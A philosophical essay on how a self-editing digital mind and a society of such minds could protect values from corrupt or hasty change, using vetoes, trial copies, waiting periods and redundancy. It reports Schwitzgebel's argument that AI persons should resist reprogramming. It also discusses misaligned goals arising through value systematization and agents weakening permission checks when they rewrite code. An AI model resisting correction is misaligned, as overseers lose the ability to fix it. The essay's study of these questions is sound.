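A digital mind could also test whether its conclusion depends on the order in which it heard the arguments, which no human can do for herself. If Ines saved a copy of herself from before her inquiry, she could run it 100 times, giving it the same eight arguments about hens in a different order each time. Those 100 orders would be a small random sample of the 40,320 possible.

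Suppose 95 copies stop caring about hens and five don't. The order then made little difference to where she ended up. She would estimate that a random order has about a 5% chance of leading to a different result, though a sample of 100 copies is consistent with anything from about 2% to 11%. She should also talk to the five, who may have made a mistake or noticed one that the others missed.

An even split would mean that her own result had been something like a coin toss. It would be a mistake to call it a discovery, or to impose it on anyone else. But the total doesn't show what tossed the coin. Suppose the strongest argument against her concern is that only beings with plans matter, and the strongest argument for it describes what pain is like. Half the copies read the argument about plans first. Either of these results would give an even split:

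| | Copies that drop the concern after reading about plans first | Copies that drop it after reading about pain first |
|---|---|---|
| Order decides | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Order makes no difference | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

If the order of the arguments determines the result, the first is probably affecting how Ines reads the second, and she could look for a way to consider both together. If the order makes no difference, she could run another hundred copies with everything in exactly the same order. If those also split evenly, something random in her thinking is deciding the matter. Either result would show that these arguments don't reliably lead her to an answer, but the question could still have one.

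Sensitivity to order isn't always a fault. A student who studies calculus before algebra will learn less than one who studies algebra first, and one of Ines's eight arguments might make sense only after another. In that case, she should count only the copies that had the necessary background instead of averaging over all of them.

Some variation may also be harmless. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by Wei Dai, considered how people's values would change if they thought for much longer. The commenter worried that slightly different versions of the same process could end in strong disagreement, because everything a person learns affects how she understands what she learns next. But the commenter also thought that, while a good process should reject slavery and avoid cults, it might not matter exactly how libertarian its conclusions were. If Ines's copies split between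 two ways of caring for hens, she might be content with either.

Agreement can mislead her too. If 100 strangers each had an independent 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority of them would be right about 97% of the time. But Ines's copies share the same memories, habits of thought and eight arguments, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she has a blind spot that makes a bad argument irresistible to her. If she has it, 95 of 100 copies reach the wrong answer, and if she doesn't, 95 reach the right one. Seeing 95 agree would therefore leave her chance of being right at 70%. A thousand copies wouldn't help, but a few people who grew up differently might.

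### When does the reflection stop?

Ines has to stop reflecting at some point, and a natural time is when nothing in her values makes her want to change them further. Armstrong, in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, warns against relying on this sign, because she would be judging her values by those same values. She started from her original moral intuitions and hoped they would lead somewhere good, but the rule for stopping doesn't refer to them. All she knows about her final values is that they give her no reason to change them, which could also be true of terrible values.

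Mistakes make this worse because they tend to end the process early. Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom, which is difficult because some cultures heavily restrict their members. If she ever drops one of the two beliefs, the difficulty disappears, and she will probably never regain that belief. Someone might also become so enamoured of one possible future that she discards her objections to it.

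A mind that stops revising its values once it finds no conflict between them will find it easiest to stop when it has very few, because fewer values make fewer pairs that could conflict. Ten values make 45 pairs, nine make 36, and one makes none.

A reader suggested a rule that resolving an inconsistency must never make a morality simpler, and Armstrong replied that he had once proposed something similar. Another comment in that discussion shows that such a rule could block moral improvement. A person who applies one moral code to people of one race and another to everyone else would have a simpler and much better morality if she dropped the distinction.

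A third commenter doubted that there should be an end point. So far, people's values have kept adapting to the societies they live in, and no society has reached a final set. Perhaps people should decide what they want the process to be like instead of describing where it ends. This avoids stopping too soon, but a civilization that plans to settle other star systems will eventually have to act on its values, whether or not they have stopped changing.

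Values can also become simpler without anyone dropping one. Richard Ngo uses the term *value systematization* for the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ines might care first about hens, then pigs, then fish, and later see all three concerns as instances of a concern for any creature that can suffer. She still has her earlier values, unlike someone who discards her belief in freedom. A rough way to tell systematizing from discarding is to check whether the new values still give the old answers in the old cases.

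But a broader value also applies to cases the old ones never covered. If Ines comes to want as little suffering as possible, she will still support the sanctuaries, but she may also favour painlessly killing every hen on Earth. Her old concern would have ruled that out, though she had never needed to consider it. Ngo thinks systematization is the most plausible way for advanced AI systems to acquire far-reaching, misaligned goals that would lead them to try to take over. So Ines should also test the new value in extreme cases before she commits to it, and treat any conflict with her old concerns as an objection to it.

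### Can an approved process still get it wrong?

All these tests look for signs that a change of values has gone wrong, which raises the question of what would make the new values wrong. On one popular view, Ines should value whatever an ideal version of her would value. Carlsmith has held something like this view, and his essay examines how anyone could specify the ideal version.

Carlsmith first tries to tell a considered change of values from a corrupted one without consulting the person's own attitudes, for instance by imagining her with full information. A human brain couldn't hold that much, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, and can't explain to him why they are good. Carlsmith would have been happy with puppies playing in the grass, which the being calls a ridiculous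 mistake. It may see something he can't, or it may have turned into an alien with his name, and he can't tell which just from knowing that it has more information.

To identify her ideal self, a person could use the methods of reflection she approves of now, but she may have conflicting opinions about those methods, and some of her opinions may be mistaken. Using the methods her ideal self would approve of is circular, because she would first have to know who that self is. Carlsmith concludes that she can't leave the whole matter to an imagined better self. She can treat such selves as advisers, and if nearly all of them reject a plan, that counts against it, but she has to choose for herself how far to follow them.

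In the discussion under Dai's post, one participant said that, as an anti-realist, he would consider his true values to be whatever he ended up with after reflecting in a way he endorsed. Another replied with an analogy in which someone asks you for the prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long. You use the best method you can think of. It quickly finds 2 and 7, and after a hundred years it has found nothing else, so you report that the number is 2 × 7 × some enormous prime. Then someone suggests another divisor. You check, and it works, so your answer was wrong even though you had fully endorsed the method. Next, the same person hypnotizes you into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, and when you wake up you thank him for the information.

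The first participant objected that the analogy was circular. A number has the same factors whatever method is used to find them, but he thought no values were correct independently of the process that produces them. He conceded that something in the analogy seemed right, because he didn't yet know which process he would endorse, and choosing one felt partly like finding out who he was. Someone else denied that humans have "true values" that already cover unfamiliar situations, and argued that people extend their values as they meet new situations and can legitimately do so in more than one way.

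The objection shows that the analogy is not a proof. You can work out 2 × 2 yourself and find that the hypnotist's answer is wrong, but Ines has no such calculation for her values. The analogy still works wherever she has some independent check. If she cares about a creature because she believes it can feel pain, and it turns out to be an unfeeling robot, her approved process has failed by her own standard. Most people who deny that there are moral facts would still refuse hypnosis, so they too distinguish information from interference. They need an account of the difference that doesn't depend on what they would say after waking up.

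Dai thinks humans are easy to manipulate with plausible philosophical arguments and overestimate how good they are at philosophy, so a long reflection might go wrong early without anyone noticing. Ord was more hopeful in his reply. He pointed out that people have made great moral progress over three thousand years, often in bad conditions and without a formal plan, and he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That seems reasonable for human societies, but it is less reassuring for minds that can edit themselves in a minute.

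Another worry AI agents might have is that their values were never their own. Claude raised it after reading the document that sets out its character, and the philosopher Richard Chappell answered in *On the incoherence of pure self-creation*. Following Galen Strawson, he argues that nothing can control its own origin, so no mind could have chosen its first values. Humans got theirs from evolution, culture and chance. He sees no reason why deliberate design should threaten a mind's autonomy more than natural selection does. On his view, a mind can be fully autonomous if its values are coherent, it endorses them on reflection, and they guide its behaviour as it would like.

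Claude said that this helped, which is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since training may also have made Claude agreeable. But Chappell seems right that designing a mind isn't enough to make its values someone else's. His answer is less useful for judging later changes. A newly trained AI agent had no earlier values for its developers to override, but Elsa did, and after the cult changed her values she could have met all of Chappell's conditions. The same is true of Ines after an edit that also made her approve of the change.

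## What safeguards could a mind build into itself?

An edit can leave Ines happy with whatever it changed, so she has to set up any safeguards beforehand. Unlike a human, she can save a copy of herself, test new values on another copy, and give someone else control of the tools for changing her. None of these safeguards would identify the right values for her. Each could stop some bad edits, but it would also stop or delay some good ones.

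### Asking an earlier copy

Suppose Ines saves a complete copy of herself on 1 January and makes a rule that nobody may edit her values without that copy's approval. In June she wants to stop caring about hens, so she writes down the proposed edit and her reasons. A technician loads the January copy, shows her the proposal, answers her questions, and makes the edit only if the January copy approves. The saved file doesn't change, so the copy loaded to judge the next proposal won't remember this one.

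A mind could have its original version judge each proposed edit, to guard against edits that look good only to someone who has already changed. In the thought experiment where Gandhi is offered money to take pills that each make him slightly more willing to kill, this safeguard would have stopped him after the fifth pill, because the original Gandhi would have judged the sixth as a full pacifist.

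However, the January copy knows nothing about what happened after January. If Ines's reasons depend on a study published in April, someone has to explain it, and whoever chooses what the copy hears has some power over her verdict. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest waking several copies, briefing each one differently, and letting them discuss what to tell further copies. They think this would make the verdict much less arbitrary, though it might still depend somewhat on the briefing.

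A veto on new edits also doesn't repair a mind that has already gone wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, found this problem in software agents, though their experiments concerned permissions, not values. Language models repeatedly rewrote programs that check whether a user may do something, and the researchers kept the first, correct version of each program. In one comparison, a model proposed two replacements for a program that was already faulty. In 14 cases, the current program and both replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left a faulty one running in all 14, while going back to the original restored safety every time. Ines's rule therefore needs to specify what happens if the January copy rejects the proposed edit and is also appalled by the current Ines.

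Approvals can also go out of date. Some of the rewritten programs ran faster because they reused the results of earlier permission checks. They passed every test until the researchers added permissions that someone further up the chain could withdraw. Then 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized became unsafe. In a related experiment, ranking programs by their old test scores kept unsafe ones in use in 22 of 48 runs, even though each of those runs had a correct program in storage.

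The founder was a good fallback because the researchers knew it was correct. Ines doesn't know that about her January self.

### Trying the new values first

Ines could instead make the edit on a copy. The copy lives with the new values for a year and reports back, and Ines then decides whether to make the same edit to herself.

A trial is a good way to find side effects. The copy might have lost interest in her friends as well as in hens, or started breaking small promises. Ines should give more weight to what the copy does than to her opinion of the edit, which is much less useful because it comes from the changed mind. Ines could also ask the January copy to read the record of the year.

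There are other reasons to distrust the copy's report. If rejecting the edit means that Ines will delete the copy, the copy has a reason to praise the edit, so she should promise in advance to treat the copy the same way whatever she decides. The people assessing the copy might also come to share its new values after listening to it for long enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss this risk for testers in general. They propose that if even a few testers suspect it has happened, they can raise the alarm, and both the testers and the mind they were testing go back to an earlier state.

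A year may also be too short for the new values to matter. The upload who audits shipping accounts faces a decision that depends on her concern for wild animals only about once in a thousand years, so ten trial copies living for ten years each would have only about a 10% chance of facing one. It would be better to simulate such a decision, as *AGI and Lock-in* recommends for high-stakes situations, but someone would have to think of the decision first.

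### Slowing down

A waiting period protects Ines against passing moods. On one day in a hundred, her wish for an easy life outweighs her concern for hens. Suppose she has to ask for an edit, then ask again exactly thirty days later. She would delete the concern only if the wish outweighed it on both days. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000 for any given starting day, so the concern has about a 96% chance of lasting the year, compared with less than 3% without the waiting period.

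The calculation assumes that her bad days are independent. They won't be if the meat company's job offer is still open a month later. The rule also has to specify whether to count calendar days or the days Ines experiences. If she runs at a thousand times human speed, thirty calendar days give her about 82 years to think. If she pauses herself for those thirty days, she will wake up in the same mood, with no time to think. It seems best to count only the time she lives through.

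*Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) suggests phasing changes in instead of just delaying them. A system could run a new component slowly at first and speed it up as confidence grows, or add it to only a few of its copies. It could also keep some older copies running unchanged indefinitely. These measures give the rest of the system time to react to a problem, but somebody still has to notice it.

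After waiting thirty days, Ines might still want each small edit in a long series. A limit on how far her values can move in total would eventually stop the series. Suppose each edit preserves 99% of her current values and she may never fall below 90% of her January values. Ten edits leave her at 90.4%, and the rule blocks the eleventh. She has to keep measuring from the same January. If she resets the starting point every year and uses her full allowance each time, only about 35% of her original values will remain after ten years.

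But it is hard to say what 90% of someone's values means. Ines could answer the same 1,000 questions every year and allow herself to change at most 100 answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends checking present agents' behaviour periodically on a fixed set of tasks. If only 80 of Ines's questions concern animals, though, she could stop caring about animals altogether and stay within the limit. The limit could also block large improvements, since a person who grew up defending slavery and came to oppose it might have to change far more than a tenth of her answers.

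### Records and keys

If Ines makes a bad edit anyway, a good record lets someone reverse it. For each edit, she could store what she changed, who changed it, why, and a complete copy of herself from just before. She needs the complete copy because restoring only the old value could leave later habits in place, as with Tallam's hasty agent. But the edited Ines may see no reason to load that copy, so she could arrange in advance for every edit to expire after a year, and the saved copy to load, unless the January copy agrees to renew the edit.

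*Goals That Grow Back*, a 2026 post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes a permanent record of what a mind thought of its successor just before the change. The record would make it harder for a mind that once cared about hens, for example, to persuade itself later that it never really had, though it wouldn't stop a bad edit.

None of these rules will help if Ines can edit them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that controls which edits it accepts can keep performing well in the short term while later corrections affect it less and less. Ines may therefore want to remove her own access to the editing tools.

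*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes such a design for AI agents, with five layers of goals: a fixed safety constitution, a founding mission, the owner's goal, an aim drawn from experience, and the current task. A lower layer can narrow a higher one but can't override it. The agent may adopt a new subgoal by itself if the change is reversible and adds no permissions, and if the subgoal has a time or budget limit and a way to measure success. The owner must approve any change to the agent's mission. Under a similar arrangement, Ines could take up chess whenever she liked but would need someone else's agreement to stop caring about hens.

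An upload shouldn't have an owner, so she would have to choose who holds the keys needed to edit her values. If the meat company held them, it would no longer need to persuade her of anything. She could give keys to three friends and require two of them to agree, though her friends might edit their own values too, or all lose touch with her. Any change to the approval procedure needs separate scrutiny. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends checking whether a revised procedure produces better changes or only alters the criteria for accepting them.

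### How long could a stored mind last?

Several of these safeguards depend on a saved copy that stays accurate, perhaps for thousands of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this is one of the easier parts. They compare a stored mind with a text such as the Bible. Its writers didn't record enough of their views for us to find out what they would have thought about new technologies, but a civilization that had stored their minds could wake them and ask.

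Storage media do decay, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose Ines keeps three, and each has a 1% chance of corruption in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are corrupted is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

More copies reduce it very quickly.

| Copies | Chance that a majority is corrupted in a year |
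|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% |
| 7 | 0.00003% |

Someone has to compare the copies every year and replace any that differ from the majority. Without repairs, each copy would have an even chance of being corrupted after 69 years, and a majority of three would then be no more reliable than a single copy. With yearly repairs, three copies still have about a 26% chance of failing within a thousand years, while seven have about a 0.03% chance.

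Error-correcting codes protect a file with less storage than whole copies would need. They add extra data that lets a computer detect and repair damage. Under certain assumptions, a modest, fixed proportion of extra data can make errors as rare as anyone likes. A running mind's calculations need protection too. Computers can divide them into parts, do each part on several machines, and pass the most common result to the next part. The redundancy needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much per step as a calculation of a million.

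A meteor can destroy every copy in a building, so the copies need to be far apart. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if copies were spread across the Earth, and eventually across space, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. They conclude that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They are less sure about preserving the institutions than about storing the values.

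### When every copy changes together

All of this protects Ines's saved copies from random damage, but a mind's values can also change while its hardware works perfectly, because it has learned something or heard a persuasive argument. If an argument convinces one January copy, it will probably convince the other two.

Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that some argument or pressure moves every copy in the same direction. The chance that a majority changes is now about 0.53% with three copies and 0.50% with seven, so the four extra copies barely reduce it. The calculation is the same whether or not the argument is sound.

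An inactive copy of a mind can't be swayed by an argument, but it can't judge new cases either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having minds with less exposure to such arguments supervise those with more. A supervisor could read a summary of the other mind's conclusions, or watch for changes in its goals without seeing the reasons for them. An institution that was very afraid of change could even keep its minds away from any argument that caused trouble. In the extreme, this could stop progress in philosophy altogether.

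A safeguard that blocked every change in a mind's values would defeat the purpose of a long reflection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods for preserving values would suppress the changes that come from reflection along with the ones most people would want to avoid. They think it might be good for an institution to resist every kind of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But building such an institution would require some of the same techniques as locking in a particular set of values.

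### The Russian and his wife

The main objection to giving an earlier self a veto is that it preserves that self's mistakes. A story from Parfit (1984) illustrates what is at stake. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

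Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably refuse. Most of us believe, he notes, that someone can release us from a promise we made to him if his judgment is clear. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. We might keep a promise to refuse a friend cigarettes even when he asks for them, because addiction clouds his judgment, but the husband is thinking clearly. His wife can consider herself still bound only if she believes that the young man to whom she made the promise has, in a sense, ceased to exist.

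In the version in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), the young man speaks only of his "later self", without the word "corrupted". Adding that word makes it easier to side with him. If he had instead believed in serfdom and made his wife promise never to let him free his serfs, the arrangement would be the same, but most people would want her to break the promise.

Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that the story conflicts with Parfit's own view of promises, on which one self can't bind another. If the middle-aged man is different enough that he can't release his wife from her promise, then the young man was giving away land that would belong to someone else. The wife has also lived through those twenty years and may have become a later self too, in which case her promise no longer binds her. Beck adds that if the young man has ceased to exist, she is arguably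 his widow, and the document doesn't cover a widow's consent.

Ines's veto raises the same dilemma. If she is one person throughout, she should be able to cancel her own rule, as the general can cancel his order. But if her January and June versions are different selves, the January self is restricting someone who never agreed to it. Parfit writes that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote". Ines is better off than the wife in one respect, because she can wake the January copy, explain what has happened and ask to be released, though the copy may still refuse for a bad reason.

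The best defence of both arrangements may be that a change of mind would harm others, whether people or hens. The peasants would lose the land if the husband changed his mind, which gives his wife a reason to refuse even if she owes nothing to the young man. But this defence works only because giving them the land was a good idea.

### Approving the method

Perhaps the earlier self should approve only the method of change and leave the conclusion open. The young Russian could have asked his wife to consent only if he changed his mind after a year of thought that included talking to the peasants and hearing the best case for keeping his promise. The January Ines could approve a list of methods, such as studying hens or arguing with people who disagree, and exclude edits that come with a job offer. If the June Ines followed an approved method, the technician would make the edit even if the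 January copy disliked the result.

To see when this would help, suppose Ines will consider 100 changes to her values during her life, of which 40 would make things better and 60 would make things worse by the same amount.

| Rule | Good changes made | Bad changes made | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Refuse every change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Methods that pass 75% of good changes and 20% of bad ones | 30 | 12 | +18 |
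| Methods that pass 50% of each | 20 | 30 | −10 |

A mind could screen each proposed change to its values using its own methods of moral reasoning. This works well if it can use them to tell good changes from bad ones. If it can't, it would do better to lock its values against change. The mind might find it hard to know whether its methods are good enough, because its judgment of them could contain the same mistakes as its values.

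The choice of methods can also settle the conclusion in advance. If the young Russian had allowed only methods that involved living among socialists, he could have claimed to be open-minded while making sure he never changed. A sincere person might do this by accident. Someone who thinks only formal argument counts, for example, will reject spending ten years on a farm as a method of reflection.

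So the list of methods has to be open to revision too. Bukatin makes this point about any property that a changing community of minds tries to preserve. The members can't fix its definition at the start, because they will have to discover and refine it as they go. He says the process of refining it should itself be fair and stay fair, and warns that a rigged process might be as bad as none. He doesn't specify what would make it fair, and if Ines decides that now, her present self will again have made the final decision.

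A related proposal is to build a mind that doesn't resist approved changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter an AI agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates sent through designated channels. The agent chooses its actions as if these updates wouldn't change its goal, so it gains nothing by blocking them. But it also has no reason to care what an update contains, so the safeguard depends on who can use the channels.

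### What happens to the trial copies?

If Ines tests an edit on a copy of herself and then rejects the edit, she has to decide what to do with the copy, who may be conscious and want to go on living. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. This concern applies to uploads, since they are human minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that it might be possible to design AI systems for which these methods are harmless.

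Ines could agree beforehand that she will accept deletion if she wakes up as the copy. But the edit changes the copy, who may no longer accept what Ines agreed to. Beck's objection about the estate applies here too, except that a life is now at stake. Shulman's superorganisms avoid the problem because their members don't mind being deleted, a value few people have and perhaps few should want.

The length of the trial probably matters. *Persons in Prospect* quotes Parfit's discussion of a man who will soon die and be survived by a replica made that morning. Parfit thinks the short overlap makes little difference, because the replica is continuous with the man as he was a few hours earlier. It would matter if they had lived separately for forty years. By similar reasoning, Ines still has almost everything that a copy loses when it is deleted after an hour, while a copy deleted after ten years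 loses friends, plans and everything it learned in that time. However, an hour is too short to find out how a new value affects a life. Testing one edit on twenty copies for ten years each would take two hundred years of life in total.

Ines could keep every copy running, but she would have to pay for their hardware. She would also have created twenty minds who don't care about hens in order to decide whether one mind should stop caring about them. Pausing the copies is cheaper and reversible, and may be the least bad choice if she has good reason to expect that someone will wake them one day.

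### Properties that survive every edit

Ines might not need to check each edit if she could prove that some property of her mind would survive all of them. Such a property is called an invariant. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents gives an example, but it applies only to minds that choose perfectly and foresee what their edits will do.

Bukatin searched for research on invariants in self-modifying systems and found very little apart from a series of studies by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He also doubts that proofs could be enough, because a proof may rest on an inaccurate description of the system or contain a mistake.

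*GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes a design for AI systems and argues informally that it might preserve their initial goals while they radically improve themselves. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes higher-level goals that would either keep a system's other goals stable or control how fast they change.

*Goals That Grow Back* adds a way for goals to recover from damage. Goertzel says that deleting the statement of a goal from most present AI systems would remove the goal itself. In a person, a goal such as honesty also exists in habits, memories and relationships, and would probably grow back from them. He wants to build AI systems whose values can regrow in the same way, and to combine this with a gate that examines deliberate edits. Both are needed because the gate alone would let values slowly erode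 through forgetting and tampering, and one approved edit could be too large for regrowth alone to repair.

If a mind caps the size of each edit and repairs drift between edits, its total drift can stay limited however many edits it makes. Suppose each edit moves Ines's values at most 1 unit, and repair then halves their distance from her original values before the next edit. Immediately after each of the first four edits, her values are at most 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 units from the originals, and the distance never reaches 2. Without repair, two hundred edits could move them 200 units. An attacker could cause that much drift without touching her values, by depriving the repair process of computing resources.

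Goertzel says that the mathematical theory is done and that experiments will follow. He proposes copying a system into an isolated environment, damaging one of its goals in controlled ways and measuring how quickly the goal recovers. He says a single agent with one monitored value would provide the first such measurement. Zhang and colleagues have built and tested agents with a stored founder and a rule for falling back on it, but those agents preserve correct handling of permissions rather than final values. Nobody appears to have built a mind and shown that its final values survive when it repeatedly changes itself.

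As a reader of Goertzel's post has pointed out, the system measures how far a mind has moved from its present goal and how well it can recover, but not whether the mind had a good reason to move. Even if Goertzel's experiments succeed, the system could therefore treat a correction as damage and repair it. Ines might conclude after years of honest inquiry that she had been wrong about hens, then find a month later that her old concern had returned.

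## What rules could a reflecting society adopt?

Ines can protect her own values with saved copies and waiting periods, but she can't stop other people from editing theirs. If enough of them give up caring about hens in exchange for a raise, her concern may not affect what the civilization decides. A society that wants its reflection to affect its decisions needs rules for everyone that cover both the edits and the competition that makes them attractive.

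### Letting machines do the competing

Paul Christiano's proposal deals with competition, which includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. He contrasts it with deliberation, which includes thinking about what we want, learning, and talking through disagreements. Competition pushes people towards whichever beliefs spread best, and he expects it to accelerate as AI systems begin to compete on people's behalf.

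Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could pause their competition while they work out what they want. But they would have to stop fighting and also halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano thinks this is too uncertain to rely on, so he suggests decoupling instead. Alice and Bob go on competing, but they keep the competition from affecting their conclusions. Each leaves the competing to a trusted AI system that earns money, fights if it has to, and keeps its owner safe. Once Alice knows what she wants, she tells her system how to use what it has gathered. She loses almost nothing by not competing herself, because her own efforts would add so little.

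If Ines had such a system, she wouldn't need the meat company's salary, so its offer would tempt her less. But this works only if the system serves her. If the most competitive AI systems have goals of their own, she has only added another competitor. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that in a strange enough situation, the system may not know what she would want. It would then have to ask her, and she would have to do the thinking she had hoped to postpone.

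Christiano also wants human nature to change slowly, which would limit the pace of editing without banning it. Being able to make a person much smarter doesn't oblige anyone to do it. The moral change that people know and trust comes from many people talking, adjusting their norms a little and raising new generations. He pictures a community that keeps living recognizably human lives and very cautiously removes, piece by piece, what it dislikes about itself.

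Christiano doesn't expect deliberation to be completely separated from competition, because persuasion is part of both. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments, but Bob can mislead her or play on her fears, and each has a motive to become smarter faster than the other. They could think separately for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and one of them might turn hostile before they met again. They could also agree to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. Christiano admits he has no clean answer.

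Alice and Bob would probably treat each other most fairly under an agreement made before either knew who would end up more powerful. But their machines compete much faster than they can talk, so they may learn who won before they have agreed on anything. Christiano suggests that they could quickly promise to avoid learning the result until they have a better agreement.

### Has competition kept people honest?

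Christiano finds decoupling a little frightening because a community that keeps making mistakes about the world normally loses influence to its competitors. If trusted machines protect its share of the universe, the community can use that share for something absurd, and others can do little but wait for its members to recognize their mistake. He would like to keep some harmless competition, such as states trying to be the best place to live.

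Wei Dai replied that the danger could be much greater. He suggested that today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest, or through other societies adopting them to avoid conquest or catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, the standards might drift as fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to show others what sort of person they are. He thought bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

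Christiano guessed 10% for errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% for harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first figure but would do little about the second, which would reduce the total from 20% to about 15%. He rated the whole problem about as important as AI alignment, with between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment.

He saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck, while Dai asked why he was so sure they would recover. History doesn't settle this, because every society so far has consisted of people who die and can't rewrite their motives. A digital mind could remove its own willingness to reconsider. Dai's estimate therefore seems more plausible for digital minds than for humans, unless something prevents such edits.

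Christiano would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible, even when people want to make them, because he thinks much of the avoidable loss would come from people locking in a poor view. Such restrictions could stop MacAskill's zealot from making himself permanently certain of his religion, and could also stop Ines from locking in her concern for hens.

### Votes, copies and consent

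*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists many tentative principles for a society that includes digital minds. One is that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate the creation of minds or change the rule of one person, one vote.

Suppose that in a society of 1,000 people, 600 want to protect hens and 400 don't. If a meat company makes 300 copies of one opponent, it wins the vote 700 to 600. Society could prevent this by making a person and all their copies share one vote. That rule seems fair on the first day, but less so after twenty years, when two copies may disagree as much as any two strangers. The rule also wouldn't stop the company from winning by persuading 101 of the 600 to edit away their concern.

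Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should make an AI that can give informed consent work without it. But they don't consider consent a reliable protection when somebody has engineered the AI to give it, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an enormous exploited class.

The ability to alter minds could help people end addictions, keep promises and develop virtues. But someone might adopt a new motive without foreseeing a drawback, and then be unwilling to give the motive up. Employers, churches or political movements might press their members to adopt extreme loyalty, and rival groups might respond by demanding even more. If a mind had exact copies, an attacker could experiment on one until it found a weakness, then exploit that weakness in all the others.

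Bostrom and Shulman suggest stricter consent standards, limits on some alterations, and AI guardians that stand between people and very persuasive systems. They would also let earlier saved states of a mind veto a change after seeing its effects. Above all, they would avoid many permanent choices early on, especially choices that might remove the will to reverse them.

### Minds with their values built in

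Rules about editing wouldn't cover a mind whose makers fixed its values before they switched it on. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) compares two conscious spacecraft. Sun Probe wakes in orbit and immediately sets off on a three-day scientific mission that will end with its joyful death in the Sun. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other lives and eventually becomes a solar scientist. By the time it leaves on the same mission, the two may differ only in their memories.

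Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that Second Probe's choice is more fully its own. They propose that any AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should have an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change them. One of their reasons is that such minds might become wiser than we are, so we shouldn't confine them to values we would choose.

Whether digital minds can question their values matters for what a civilization can learn as well as for fairness. If a million Sun Probes agree that solar research is worth dying for, they add nothing to their designer's opinion, whereas a million Second Probes might. But the freedom to question a value doesn't have to include a tool for deleting it in a minute, since Second Probe relied on years of experience rather than an editing program.

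Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that minds with open values would be less useful and more dangerous than minds with fixed ones, and that it might be wise never to create any that deserve this freedom. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that an AI with the moral standing of a person should be inclined to reconsider its designers' values, and to resist reprogramming when circumstances warrant it. He would allow an exception if a safe, aligned superintelligence were the only way to save humanity.

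Schwitzgebel's argument implies that it is wrong to build Christiano's trusted machines to be unconditionally loyal if they are persons. The objection doesn't apply if they aren't, but Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will be able to tell within the next twenty years. Bostrom and Shulman are more permissive. They don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives, but if the AI was likely to be miserable, they wouldn't accept its approval of its own existence as enough to justify creating it.

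### Four rules for value edits

A society could adopt any of these four rules, or a mixture of them.

| Rule | What enforcement requires | Effect on liberty | Room for useful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all value edits | Inspecting every mind | Nobody may change a value that torments them | None |
| License them | The same, and an agency that people trust | Strangers judge each person's reasons | As much as the agency allows |
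| Allow them, but edited minds lose political weight | Inspecting everyone who votes | Editing is free, but has a political price | Plenty, though improved minds have no vote |
| Keep an unedited population with a decisive say | Inspecting only that population | Everyone else may edit, but most people lose the final say | Plenty, but only outside that population |

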